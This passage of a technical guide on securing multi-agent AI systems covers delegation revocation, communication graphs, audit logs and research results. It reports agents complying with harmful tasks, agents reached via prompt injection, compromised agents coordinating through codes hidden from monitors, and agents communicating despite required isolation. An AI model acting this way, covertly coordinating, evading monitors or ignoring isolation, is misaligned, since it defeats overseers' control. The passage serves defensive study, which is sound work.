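An attacker could also cause a wrongful revocation. Ghifiardi's gateway rejects alerts that are forged, repeated or more than 30 seconds old. But if a hidden instruction in an invoice made Reader try a decoy key, the alert would be genuine, and the company would shut down its own invoice processing.

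Ghifiardi recommends responses that are narrow and reversible. The gateway in the study blocked only the client that had triggered the alert, and only for 15 minutes. This limits the harm from a mistaken block, but a hijacked agent also regains access after 15 minutes if nobody has investigated. Automatic reinstatement may be acceptable for an agent that reads public documents. Requiring a person to approve reinstatement would be safer for Payments.

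*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends four states for an agent in a registry: registered, active, suspended and retired. A suspended agent cannot act but, like a retired one, keeps its entry. What has to happen before it returns depends on why the company suspended it:

- After a credential leak, the agent needs a new key.
- If someone planted false information in its memory, the operator has to remove it or restore an earlier copy.
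- If its model, instructions or tools changed, the owner has to approve the new version.
- After a false alarm, the agent may need no repair, but the operator should correct the rule that flagged it.

The company should issue new credentials and delegations instead of making the old ones valid again. If it removed Reader from the revocation list, a thief's copies of Reader's bearer tokens would work again until they expired. The ledger Zhu and Wang designed for copied and restored agents follows the same principle.

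The operator also has to find out what happened to the agent's unfinished work. The Payments agent might have sent the bank an order just before it was suspended, and a LangGraph workflow could repeat that step when it resumes. Checking the bank's records before restarting the agent would prevent a second payment.

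## Which agents lose authority when one delegation is withdrawn

At noon on 12 March, Payments has what it needs from the invoices and withdraws its delegation to Reader. Audit still delegates to Reader, and Reader still passes documents to Translator. The company's software has to work out who should now lose access, and there are three common ways to do it:

- Revoke the agent. Reader loses everything it holds, including the authority that came from Audit. Translator's only delegation comes from Reader, so Translator has no valid authority left either.
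- Revoke everything below the arrow. The software follows the arrows onward from Reader and cuts off every agent it finds, which again means Reader and Translator. If Audit had also delegated to Translator directly, Translator would lose that authority too.
- Revoke one arrow. The software deletes the delegation from Payments to Reader and cuts off only the agents that now have no authority from anyone. In this case, that is nobody.

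Either of the broader methods stops Audit from using Reader, although nobody decided to stop Audit. This error is over-revocation, in which an agent loses authority it should have kept. The opposite error, under-revocation, leaves an agent with authority it should have lost.

Database engineers faced the same problem fifty years ago. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes an IBM database whose users could pass on access to a table and later take it back. A user who lost one grant kept the privilege if another chain of grants still led back to the table's creator. PostgreSQL, a database widely used today, behaves similarly. According to the manual page for its *REVOKE* command, if A and B have both granted a privilege to C, A can withdraw only its own grant, and C keeps the privilege.

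### The agents that depend on one arrow

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, apply this idea to agents that belong to different companies. Their definition starts from the roots of a delegation graph G, the parties whose authority everyone accepts without a further delegation. In the example, the only root is the finance director. The set reach(G) contains the roots and every agent that you can get to from a root by following the arrows. If the software removes an arrow e, the agents that lose authority are

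T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

The backslash means "leaving out", so the formula gives the agents that were reachable before the removal but no longer are. A program can calculate this by searching the graph twice, which took about two milliseconds for 2,000 agents in the researchers' prototype.

The agents in T are exactly the previously reachable agents whose every path from a root used e. An agent in T had a path before the removal and has none now. Any path that avoided e would have survived, so every path must have used e. Conversely, if every path to a reachable agent used e, removing e breaks them all, so the agent is no longer reachable and belongs in T.

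### Three withdrawals

| Arrows withdrawn | Agents reachable before | Agents reachable after | Who loses authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments to Reader | Payments, Audit, Reader, Translator | Payments, Audit, Reader, Translator | Nobody |
| Payments to Reader and Audit to Reader | Payments, Audit, Reader, Translator | Payments, Audit | Reader, Translator |
| Payments to Reader, if Audit never delegated to Reader | Payments, Audit, Reader, Translator | Payments, Audit | Reader, Translator |

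When a security team withdraws both of Reader's incoming arrows at once, Reader and Translator lose all their authority. Software can easily miss this, because withdrawing only the arrow from Payments or only the one from Audit disconnects nobody. A program that checks each withdrawal separately on the original graph and combines the results will therefore revoke nobody. The program has to remove both arrows before its second search, or update the graph after each removal.

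Liu and colleagues tested this shortcut on 200 random graphs of 80 agents each, withdrawing two to four of an agent's incoming arrows at a time. Adding up the separate answers missed at least one agent in about 21 per cent of nearly 40,000 cases. It usually missed very few agents, and never more than five. Simultaneous withdrawals are most likely in an emergency, such as when a company cancels every delegation signed with a leaked key.

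The last row of the table shows a different error. Companies usually administer revocation within their own systems, so the first company's software may follow the arrows only as far as Reader. Translator then keeps working, although all of its authority came through the delegation that Payments withdrew. The first company's invoice store would still refuse Translator if it checked the whole delegation chain. The danger is at services in the second company that accepted Translator because of Reader's delegation and were not notified of the withdrawal.

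### One calculation for each permission

So far, the arrows have all stood for the same permission, but in practice Payments and Audit give Reader different ones. Payments lets Reader open invoices 305 to 315. Suppose Audit lets it open invoices 300 to 312 and last year's payment records, and Reader has passed access to invoices 311 and 314 on to Translator.

| Permission | From Payments | From Audit | After Payments withdraws |
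|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoice 311 | Yes | Yes | Reader and Translator keep it |
| Read invoice 314 | Yes | No | Reader and Translator lose it |
| Read last year's payment records | No | Yes | Reader keeps it |

The calculation has to run separately for each permission, on a graph containing only the arrows that carry that permission. If it ran once, on a graph with unlabelled arrows, Reader would still be connected to the director, so nothing would change and Reader could keep opening invoice 314, which only Payments had allowed. Each delegation record in VERA therefore names a resource, an action and any conditions.

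### What the tests measured

For their main test, Liu and colleagues ran each of 25 combinations of LangGraph workflow and input 20 times, producing 500 recorded runs and 2,000 signed delegations. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent received authority from more than one other agent, as Reader does. In 8, agents from different companies shared an agent.

The researchers then replayed 1,960 withdrawals of a single delegation. In 320 of them, the agent that had received the delegation still had authority from another source. Revoking every agent below the withdrawn delegation wrongly cut that agent off in all 320. This method revoked the right agents in only 35.7 per cent of the 1,960 withdrawals, because agents further down often had another source of authority too. Revocation confined to one company was right in 49 per cent of the withdrawals, but missed at least one agent that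 should have lost authority in all 880 cases where the effects crossed a company boundary.

The one-arrow rule was right every time, but it had to be, because the researchers used the same formula to define the right answer. Each combination ran 20 times with the same result, so the 320 cases probably represent only 16 different withdrawals. The researchers chose the workflows, so 13 in 25 is not an estimate of how often real systems share agents.

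A test closer to real systems used 47 graphs extracted from the code of 28 public LangGraph applications. Of these, 31 contained a step with more than one incoming arrow. The method requires graphs without loops, and only 18 met that condition. In those 18, revoking everything below gave the wrong answer for 54.9 per cent of the arrows. But the arrows show which step can follow which, and a program can move from one step to the next without delegating any authority.

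The stress tests used artificial graphs of 100 to 2,000 agents, in which a few agents had very many connections. Revoking every agent below the withdrawn delegation always cut off some that should have kept their authority, an average of about 6 in the smallest graphs and up to 80 in the largest. The number of agents wrongly cut off can therefore grow with the size of a system, but the tests do not measure how common the problem is, because the graph generator gave most agents several sources of authority.

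### Mistakes in the map

The formula gives the right answer only for the graph it receives. If the company's map lacks the arrow from Audit to Reader, the software will cut Reader off wrongly. If the map lacks the arrow from Reader to Translator, Translator will keep its access. A withdrawal also has no effect at a service until that service receives it.

Another company may not want to take the answer on trust, and the first company may not want to reveal its whole graph. VERA therefore attaches evidence to each revocation. Suppose the first company announces that Reader and Translator have lost their authority. The second company's software checks three things:

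1. Each agent that keeps its authority has at least one path of signed delegations from a root, with no withdrawn arrow on it.
2. Each agent that loses authority comes with a signed list of every delegation it has accepted. Any that nobody has withdrawn must come from another agent that is also losing authority.
3. The two groups together match a signed list of all the agents that were reachable before.

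If somebody left the arrow from Audit off Reader's list to make Reader look disconnected, the list would no longer match the one Reader's company signed. In the LangGraph tests, the software rejected all 260 attempts to leave something out. The check still depends on each company signing honest lists and on agents recording every delegation they accept. An agent that creates a capability token offline might not record the delegation.

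The map must also record who delegated to whom, because a list of current permissions doesn't show who should lose authority when a delegation is withdrawn. Suppose a company's director authorises Payments, which delegates to Reader. In a second company, the director has also authorised Reader directly. The same agents can read invoices in both companies, but if each director withdraws Payments' authority, Reader should lose access only in the first. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of different delegation graphs with the same permissions grows extremely fast. A chain of N agents below a root has N(N − 1)/2 possible shortcuts, which are direct delegations that skip one or more agents without changing who can reach whom. Each shortcut may be present or absent, so there are 2^(N(N − 1)/2) different graphs, or 64 for four agents and about 35 trillion for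 ten.

The delegation graph takes little storage, since ten agents and one permission need only a yes or no for each of 100 possible arrows. But an agent that relies on a summary instead can misjudge who loses authority after a revocation. Choi and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 pairs of cases with the same current permissions but opposite correct answers after a revocation. With the full history, it got both cases right in 30 of 32 pairs. With a short summary, it never got both right, because the summaries of the two cases were identical and no model could have told them apart. The record of delegations therefore belongs in a database outside the model, where the enforcement point can read it.

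Delegations can also form a loop. Suppose Audit has never delegated to Reader, and Translator has delegated the right to read invoice 311 back to Reader. When Payments withdraws its delegation, Reader still has one from Translator, whose own authority came from Reader. A program that only checked whether Reader had another delegation would leave both agents authorised indefinitely. Griffiths and Wade identified this error in 1976 and solved it by recording when each grant was made. A search from the director also avoids it, because the search never reaches either agent.

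### When one surviving path is not enough

Liu and colleagues assume that an agent has authority if any one path of delegations connects it to a root. Some companies will want a stricter rule for sensitive documents, under which Reader may open a contract only if both Payments and Audit have approved. Under that rule, Reader and Translator both lose their authority if either delegation is withdrawn.

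Zhu and Wang's procedure for stopping unfinished work handles both rules by listing the smallest combinations of grants that would give an agent authority. If approval from either Payments or Audit is enough for Reader, its list is {Payments}, {Audit}. If Reader needs both, the list has one entry, {Payments, Audit}. Withdrawing a grant removes every combination that contains it, and an agent with no combinations left loses its authority.

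Starting with the director, the search now adds an agent only when enough of that agent's arrows come from parties already added, and it repeats this until it can add no others. If Reader needed two approvals and had three, it would keep its authority after one withdrawal but lose it after a second.

Even when one remaining delegation path is enough for an agent to keep its authority, that path may not cover the job in progress. Suppose Reader is sending invoice 311 to Translator on behalf of Payments when Payments withdraws its delegation. Reader may still read the invoice for Audit, but Audit never asked for a translation. Zhu and Wang require each job to record which authority it is using. After a withdrawal, the job can continue only if the system explicitly moves it to another valid authority without expanding what the job is allowed to do. Otherwise, Reader could use Audit's permission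 to finish work that Payments has cancelled.

Designs also differ in what happens to authority that Reader has already passed on. Suppose Payments delegated to Reader at 9:00, Reader delegated to Translator at 9:05, and Audit delegated to Reader at 9:10. If Payments then withdraws its delegation, VERA's formula lets Translator continue, because a path through Audit still exists. Griffiths and Wade's database would cancel Translator's access, because at 9:05 Reader had only Payments' authority to give. Griffiths and Wade also let users label a grant, so that withdrawing it cancels everything passed on under the same label, even if other grants exist.

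Tokens tied into a chain behave much like labelled grants. When Payments' delegation ends, Translator's token stops working too, and Reader has to issue a new one under Audit's authority. This stops the cancelled job and leaves Reader free to work for Audit, which is probably what the director would want.

### After a compromise

Payments might also lose its delegations because an attacker has hijacked it. Suppose this happened at 10:40 and the security team found out at 11:00. The team could remove every arrow into and out of Payments, and the formula would correctly show that Reader still has Audit's authority. But the attacker had 20 minutes to send Reader malicious instructions through Payments. If one of them worked, the attacker can now do anything Audit allows Reader to do.

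In this situation, it is safer to suspend everything below Payments, including Reader and Translator, and to reinstate each agent after checking it. Audit may lose a few hours of work, which usually costs less than leaving a hijacked agent connected. The right method depends on the reason for the withdrawal:

| Reason | What to revoke |
|---|---|
| Payments no longer needs Reader | The arrow from Payments to Reader |
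| A thief has copied Reader's key | All of Reader's credentials and delegations |
| An attacker has hijacked Payments | Payments and, until somebody has checked them, all agents below it |
| A new version replaces Payments | Payments, but not the work it has passed on |

The last row requires a kind of revocation that *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) added to the IBM design. This kind of revocation withdraws a user's privilege without automatically cancelling what that user has granted to others. In an agent system, another party, such as the director or the new version of Payments, would have to take over the delegation to Reader.

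Some designs always revoke everything below the withdrawn delegation. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) does so because many toolkits keep tasks in a queue, and a worker may run after somebody has cancelled the job that created it. The design avoids much of the over-revocation in the LangGraph tests because it tracks permissions instead of agents. Each permission has at most one parent, so Reader would hold one from Payments and a separate one from Audit. Revoking everything below the first would leave the second in place. This works well when a job ends normally, but after a hijack Reader would still hold the permission from Audit.

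In *Agent-ZTA*, Khan and Syed (2026) propose restricting an agent's use of a delegation without revoking the delegation. They distinguish the authority an agent has received, D, from the part it may use now, E(t), and require that E(t) ⊆ D. If the security team reports that Payments is compromised, Reader's delegation from Payments stays on record, but the enforcement point refuses Reader's riskier requests under that delegation or runs them in isolation. It also refuses a request when required information about an agent's condition is missing. Reader's work for Audit continues unless somebody reports a problem with Reader itself.

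Reports can also affect agents further up the chain. If Translator reads a malicious document, the enforcement point can reconsider what Reader and Payments may do in the same job. Revoking everything below Translator would not achieve this. Khan and Syed support the model with worked examples rather than tests on running agents, and they leave detection to other systems. If nobody notices that Payments has hijacked Reader, Reader keeps all of its authority from Audit.

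## Mapping and restricting communication between agents

Translator has received authority from Reader and has delegated none, so on the delegation graph it has no power over any other agent. But it sends translations back to Reader, which copies parts of each one into a summary, and Payments reads the summary before it proposes a payment. An attacker who controls Translator can therefore influence Payments.

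The communication graph, which records who can send messages to whom, shows this route. In the example, it has seven arrows:

- Payments to Reader, and Reader to Payments
- Audit to Reader, and Reader to Audit
- Reader to Translator, and Translator to Reader
- Payments to Audit, which checks the list of payments

### Who a compromised Translator can reach

A program can store the graph as a matrix A, in which A_ij is 1 if agent i can send messages to agent j and 0 otherwise. The entry (A^k)_ij in the kth power of A is the number of routes from i to j that take exactly k messages. Agent i can influence agent j if this number is above zero for some k.

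Translator can reach Reader in one message, and Payments and Audit in two. It can also reach Audit in three, through Reader and Payments. The table shows which agents a compromised Translator can still influence after the company changes one link.

| Change | Reader | Payments | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cut Translator to Reader | No | No | No |
| Cut Reader to Payments | Yes | No | Yes |
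| Cut Reader to Audit | Yes | Yes | Yes, through Payments |
| Filter Reader to Payments | Yes | Only through the permitted fields | Yes |

Cutting the link from Translator protects the other agents, but the company then gets no translations. As a compromise, ordinary code could filter what Reader sends to Payments, allowing only an invoice number, a supplier number, an amount, a currency and a due date. A hidden instruction or a new bank account would not fit into these fields, but Translator could still change an amount from €4,800 to €48,000.

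The calculation gives an upper limit, because a bad translation may not affect Reader's output. The order of messages also matters. If Reader sends its summary at 10:00 and the translation arrives at 10:10, the translation cannot affect that summary but may affect the next one.

### Chain, star, hierarchy and mesh

Most multi-agent systems resemble one of four shapes. The numbers below are for six agents with two-way links.

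| Shape | Who exchanges messages | Links | Longest route between two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Each agent and the next one in line | 5 | 5 messages |
| Star | A central agent and each of the others | 5 | 2 messages |
| Hierarchy | Each agent and its supervisor, with two workers at most under each supervisor | 5 | 4 messages |
| Full mesh | Every agent and every other | 15 | 1 message |

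The director's system is nearly a star with Reader at the centre. Everything Translator sends must pass through Reader, so Reader is both the best place for a filter and the most useful agent for an attacker to hijack.

Comparisons of network topologies often change more than the topology. In *Corrupting Ties* (2026), a study of how bias spreads among agents, one designated agent makes the final decision in the star and the chain, while the agents in the mesh vote. If the mesh does better, the reason may be the vote rather than the topology.

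### Experiments on how bad content spreads

In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave questions to six agents running on GPT-4o-mini. Over ten rounds, the agents read their neighbours' answers and revised their own. One of the six was an attacker that argued for wrong answers. The table shows the percentage of the other five agents' answers that were correct.

| Shape | Facts, first round | Facts, last round | Common sense, last round | Maths, last round |
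|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.5 | 84.2 | 65.4 | 83.7 |
| Ring | 93.9 | 78.2 | 61.4 | 83.9 |
| Hierarchy | 93.9 | 75.0 | 57.5 | 83.0 |
| Star | 95.0 | 66.8 | 53.5 | 84.8 |
| Full mesh | 94.1 | 80.4 | 58.3 | 85.8 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that systems with fewer connections are safer. The full mesh doesn't fit this well, since it has the most links but beat the ring, the hierarchy and the star on facts and came first in maths. The attacker's position may explain more than the number of links. The paper's measurements of its graphs are consistent with an attacker at the centre of the star, the top of the hierarchy and one end of the chain. They also imply that the star's outer agents were linked to one another in a ring, as well as to the centre.

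The mesh's accuracy on maths questions fell from 89 per cent with no attackers to 44 per cent with five. Crude content hardly spread, whatever the network's shape. The other agents still recognised almost all stereotypes as biased when the attacker defended them.

Other experiments from the same year gave partly different results. In *G-Safeguard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the share of agents that behaved wrongly after three rounds. When agents running DeepSeek-V3 were exposed to false answers to common-sense questions, the share was 55 per cent in a chain, 74 per cent in a star and 76 per cent in a random graph. When agents running GPT-4o were exposed to malicious tool results, the order reversed, with 16 per cent in the chain, 7 per cent in the star and 3 per cent in the random graph. Some of the gap in the GPT-4o results existed before the agents exchanged any messages.

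Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MASTER*, also found the lowest attack success in chains, but success varied greatly by model. After eight rounds, their attack had succeeded in 99.9 per cent of cases on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 28.2 per cent on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the 2025 percentages are mainly of historical interest.

In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a malicious user gives a multi-agent system a harmful task and none of its agents is compromised. They kept the same four specialist roles and changed only how the agents were connected. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks that systems built on GPT-4o completed.

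| Structure | Web browsing (100 tasks) | Writing code (160 tasks) | Using a desktop (44 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| Star | 31.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 |
| Chain | 16.0 | 42.5 | 15.9 |
| Mesh | 7.0 | 20.6 | 13.6 |

The star was the most dangerous structure for browsing and the chain for writing code. Hagag and colleagues suggest that the danger depends on how much of the task each agent sees. In the browsing star, the central agent split the task into small steps, such as "click this button", which looked harmless to the specialists. In the mesh, every agent saw the goal and could refuse. In the coding chain, each agent received what looked like an ordinary specification from the previous agent.

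The desktop results are weaker evidence because the star and the mesh differ by only two tasks out of 44. The mesh also completed fewer legitimate browsing tasks than the star, 81 per cent compared with 98 per cent. In the tests of different roles, the newer model GPT-5.4 completed at most 3 per cent of the harmful browsing tasks and none of the coding tasks.

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) found that false claims spread least in ring networks and most in networks with a few highly connected hubs. In most of the network shapes tested in *Colosseum* (2026), belief in a false claim about one agent rose roughly in proportion to the number of attackers repeating it.

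An experiment from October 2026 may explain some of the conflicts. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) first changed the route of a message while keeping its final wording the same. None of 27 comparisons across four models showed an effect that met their threshold of ten percentage points. Then they let the agents along the route rewrite the message. In one setting, switching from one route to another reduced wrongful actions by 33 points with GPT-5.4 and by 17 with Claude Sonnet 5, but increased them by 7 with Llama 4 Maverick. The shape of a network may therefore matter largely because it determines which agents rewrite or summarise a message.

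These results do not show that any one shape is safest, so a company has to test its own agents on their own work. It has reason to examine hubs such as Reader most closely, and it would also have to repeat the tests when agents join or leave. In *SoK*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems and found that 42 of 44 evaluations kept the same agents throughout.

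### Declaring links and enforcing them

To restrict communication between agents, a company first lists the links it wants to allow. Each entry in this allow-list gives a sender, a recipient and the kind of content that may pass, and software blocks everything else. The company can enforce the list in two places.

A network control, such as a firewall, permits connections only between listed programs. It works even if a hijacked agent ignores the list. But connections normally carry replies, so a rule that lets Reader call Translator also lets Translator reply. The firewall also usually cannot inspect encrypted messages, so it cannot distinguish an invoice amount from a hidden instruction.

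A message broker is a server that receives every message and delivers it to the recipient. When Reader sends something to Payments, the broker takes four steps:

1. It authenticates Reader.
2. It looks for an arrow from Reader to Payments in the allow-list.
3. It compares the message with the permitted fields.
4. It delivers the message or refuses it, and records the decision.

To stop agents from bypassing the broker, the company can add a firewall that lets them connect only to the broker. The broker then becomes a valuable target, since an attacker who controls it can read and change every message.

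Neither control extends into the second company. Translator might pass an invoice to five other agents there, and the first company would see only Translator. The first company is safest drawing the whole second company as one node and assuming that anything sent to Translator may reach any agent in that company.

### Comparing declared and observed links

A trace records the steps in a job. If every message carries the job's number, software can collect the senders and recipients and draw a second graph, which shows the links agents used rather than the links that should exist under the allow-list.

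Let D be the set of declared links and O the set of observed ones. The company needs to look at two differences:

- O \ D, the links that agents used although nobody declared them
- D \ O, the links that somebody declared but no agent used

Suppose the company compares the two sets after the first week of March.

| Link | Declared | Observed | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader to Payments | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
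| Payments to Audit | Yes | No | Find out whether Audit works only at the end of the month, and otherwise remove the link |
| Translator to Payments | No | Yes | Block the link and find out why enforcement failed |

The last row is the most serious, because a working firewall and broker would have blocked the message. Adding the link to the list would make the two graphs agree but would not fix the fault. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated with one another during an evaluation in which they were supposed to be isolated, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

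A company can find such gaps earlier by testing forbidden links. For example, a harmless test program could send a message from Translator's account to Payments every day and raise an alarm if the message arrives.

An observed link shows that a message passed, but not that it changed anything. Yang and colleagues surveyed 44 evaluations and found that 20 recorded full traces, but only one of those 20 produced an explicit graph of which events depended on which. Even such a graph does not prove what caused a mistake. They recommend replaying the job with one link or message removed. If Payments proposes the wrong amount in nine of ten runs with Translator's text and in none of ten without it, the text is very probably the cause. One run of each would be weak evidence, because models can give different answers to the same input.

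### Channels that are missing from the map

Agents can influence one another without sending messages. Suppose Translator saves a translation in a shared folder on Monday and Audit opens it on Friday, when Translator may no longer be running. The broker has no message to record. Reid and colleagues' definition of a link includes such files, but a map based only on messages leaves them out.

*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how errors also spread through shared memory and the document collections that agents search. One agent stores an unverified claim, and another later retrieves it and treats it as fact. A public web page can connect agents in the same way if one can post to it and another can read it.

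The solution is to give each shared place, such as a folder, its own node, with an arrow from every agent that can write to it and an arrow to every agent that can read it. This also keeps the map manageable. If 50 agents can all read and write one folder, connecting them through the folder takes 100 arrows, while connecting them directly would take 50 × 49 = 2,450. The earlier calculation of who can reach whom still works unchanged.

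Including the open web in this calculation adds a possible route from every agent that can post anywhere on it to every agent that can browse. The company can remove most of these routes by limiting which agents may post.

Removing shared memory can make a system more or less safe, depending on its topology. In Hagag and colleagues' coding tests, giving all agents the full history raised the share of harmful tasks completed from 17.5 to 23.8 per cent in the star, but lowered it from 20.6 to 15.0 per cent in the mesh. The history can help an agent carry out a harmful task, but it can also help the agent recognise that the task is harmful.

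Agents can hide communication even on a declared link. Yang and colleagues describe compromised agents that coordinate through a code inside ordinary-looking messages. The traces contain every message, but a monitor that reads them may find nothing suspicious.

### Signed claims that are false

A broker can confirm that a message came from Reader over a permitted link, but the message may still be false. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, by Zhu and colleagues, gives the example of a signed message containing a false statement that somebody has approved a $100 expense claim.

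One approach separates three graphs. The communication graph shows who can deliver a message, the authorization graph shows whose signatures can approve an action, and the execution graph shows who can request the action and whether the tool checks the approval first. An agent can therefore deliver an approval without having the right to sign one.

An action can also require several signatures. Let Q_x contain every group of signers that is large enough to approve action x. The authority cut is the size of the smallest group:

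κ(x) = min |Q|, over all Q in Q_x

If one signature is enough, κ is 1, and an attacker who controls that signer can approve a false claim. If the rule requires any two of three signers, κ is 2. Suppose the director's company accepts a supplier's new bank account only after two of Audit, the purchasing agent and the supplier-records agent sign. An attacker who controls only Audit cannot produce a valid approval.

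This holds only if each signer has its own key and honest signers do not sign unsupported claims. The communication graph can show when signers depend on the same source. If Audit and the purchasing agent both rely on Reader's summary, a hijacked Reader can get genuine signatures from both without compromising either agent. At least one signer should check the account without going through Reader, such as by calling the supplier.

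Zhu and colleagues tested Llama 4 Maverick on 80 tasks with different signing rules. It carried out the action on a false claim every time the attacker controlled enough signers to satisfy the rule, and never otherwise. The result is weak evidence about models in general, because Llama was the only model that passed the initial checks, which included checks on behaviour.

A separate test shows why the tool must verify the signatures. When approvals were invalid, Nemotron 3 Super and Llama 4 Maverick still requested the action in 52 and 54 per cent of trials, respectively. The tool refused every request, as its code guaranteed.

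Requiring several signers can also stop legitimate work. Under the two-of-three rule, Claude Sonnet 5 took the requested action in only 0.8 per cent of cases when the claim was true. More proof does not necessarily help a model judge whether a claim is true. When a message came with an authenticated delegation, Claude and Nemotron were 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to choose the action if the claim was false, and the increase was about the same if it was true. In another test, changing only the identity information had no consistent effect.

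### Cutting links during an attack

Software can also change the communication graph while agents are working. G-Safeguard does this after every round of messages. It converts what each agent has written into numbers, and a neural network that also takes account of the links estimates how likely it is that each agent is compromised. The software then removes all outgoing links of the suspected agents:

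links in the next round = current links \ outgoing links of suspected agents

Wang and colleagues trained the network on systems of eight agents and then used it on larger ones. In a system of 65 agents, 51 per cent behaved wrongly after three rounds without the defence and 12 per cent with it. But in one test, which used malicious tool results and Claude 3.5 Haiku agents in a star topology, the share was higher with the defence (25 per cent) than without it (17 per cent). *TopoSHIELD* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that another method of changing links during a run reduced toxic output by 58 per cent on GPT-4o, while the agents still succeeded at more than 90 per cent of their work.

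Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some agents are already compromised by the time the software identifies an attacker. Cutting a link stops new messages but does not undo the effects of earlier ones. Yang and colleagues distinguish more generally between containment and recovery, and find that researchers evaluate recovery less directly.

Suppose an attacker takes over Translator on 10 March and the company cuts Translator's link to Reader two days later. A false payment rule from one translation may still be in Reader's memory. Payments may have saved it with a supplier's record, and Reader may have started a helper with the rule in its instructions. Any of these copies could bring the rule back into use in April without any link to Translator.

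To recover, the company has to follow the false text forward:

1. List everything that Translator sent from 10 March onward, or from earlier if the date of the attack is uncertain.
2. Find the memories, files and helpers that contain or depend on that material.
3. Withdraw any credentials or authority that agents passed on because of it.
4. Restore or correct what remains, and test whether the original attack still has an effect.

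The second step is difficult because agents rewrite text. A search for Translator's exact words would miss a summary in which Reader rephrased them. If the company has no record of which inputs went into each summary, it may have to discard everything Reader wrote after 10 March.

Cutting one link can also leave other routes open. Yang and colleagues warn that blocking one step does not protect a system if the attacker can reach the same result another way. For example, Translator might still have permission to write to the shared folder. After every cut, the company should therefore recalculate which agents Translator can reach, including through shared places.

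### When attackers learn the map

An accurate map helps defenders find hubs such as Reader, but it would also help an attacker find them. Cheung, Guo and colleagues point out in *Illusion* (2026) that an attacker who knows the links can pick out the agents that combine others' work or hold the most privileges. The attacker may not need to steal the map. In earlier attacks, the attacker asked agents directly who they were and whom they dealt with, while newer methods infer the links from similarities between the agents' messages.

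It is less clear how much the map helps an attacker. In *MASTER*, Zhu and colleagues ran their attack with and without information about the links between agents. The compromised agents scored 87 for coordination with this information and 41 without it, where a higher score means better teamwork. The attack succeeded in 96.4 per cent of cases either way. That rate left little room for improvement, so knowing the links might matter more against a system that is harder to attack.

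Cheung and colleagues hide the real links between agents by adding decoy links. Their software generates candidate decoys, has agents send plausible but unnecessary messages over them, and keeps those that change the receiving agents' answers least. It stops adding decoys when the system's final answers begin to change too much.

They measured the attacker's accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of guessed links that are real with the share of real links that the attacker found. A perfect guess scores 1. Against the strongest attack they tested, the decoys reduced the score from over 0.87 to 0.62. When GPT-5.4 tried to infer the links from the messages, the decoys reduced its score from over 0.62 to below 0.38. The agents ran on two small models and answered test questions, so it is uncertain how well the method would work in a company.

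The strongest attack still recovered much of the map, as the remaining 0.62 shows. Every decoy message also requires an extra model call, and the company has to record which links are decoys or its own comparison of declared and observed links will raise false alarms. Because a decoy link carries real text to a real agent, adding one from Translator to Payments would give an attacker who controlled Translator a new direct route to Payments.

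## Keeping an audit record of agents and their connections

At 14:03 on 19 March, the Payments agent pays a supplier €48,000 for invoice 327, which was for €4,800. An investigator looking into the payment the next day needs to know which agents existed at 14:03, which were active, who had authorised them, which of them could reach the payment tool, and what each had received by then. The investigator cannot establish this from the company's current registry and maps, because agents may have joined, left or changed permissions overnight.

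### The events to record

Each question determines which events the company has to record as they happen.

| Question about 14:03 | Events to record |
|---|---|
| Which agents existed? | Registrations, new versions and retirements |
| Which were active? | Credentials issued and renewed, suspensions and revocations |
| Who had authorised them? | Delegations, withdrawals and approvals by people |
| Which could reach the payment tool? | Changes to the allowed links and to the tool's own access rules |
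| What had each received? | Messages, files and stored memories that entered each agent's input |
| Why did the payment go through? | The enforcement point's decision, the policy version, the action and its result |

Every entry needs a time and the identifiers of the agents involved. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), an individual draft at the IETF, adds a number shared by all entries about one job and a reference from each entry to the one that led to it. Its sample record of an action also contains the chain of delegations behind that action, which would show whether Reader opened invoice 327 for Payments or for Audit. Each service also records every request it receives, so the investigator doesn't have to rely on the agent's own record.

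A log is also much easier to search when it stores information in separate fields instead of free text. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) compared the two on artificial workloads. Every result was relevant when delegations were looked up by field, compared with only about one in 13 for a text search.

### Rebuilding the topology at 14:03

To avoid replaying years of events, the company saves a snapshot of its registry, delegations and links at regular intervals. The snapshot from 14:00 on 19 March contains four active agents, five delegations and seven links. The log then continues:

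| Entry | Happened | Logged | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 901 | 14:00:40 | 14:00:40 | Reader sends invoice 327 to Translator |
| 902 | 14:01:50 | 14:01:50 | Translator sends the translation to Reader |
| 903 | 14:02:30 | 14:02:30 | Reader sends Payments a summary with the amount €48,000 |
| 904 | 14:03:00 | 14:03:00 | The payment gateway lets Payments pay €48,000 for invoice 327 |
| 905 | 14:01:10 | 14:04:20 | The security team revokes Translator, which ends its delegation and its links |

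The registry lost its connection at 14:01, so the revocation reached the message broker and the log more than three minutes late. The investigator therefore starts from the snapshot and replays the events twice:

- By the time they happened, the revocation comes before the translation. At 14:03, four delegations and five links remained, and Translator had no authority.
- By the time they were logged, the revocation comes after the payment. At 14:03, the broker was still working with five delegations and seven links.

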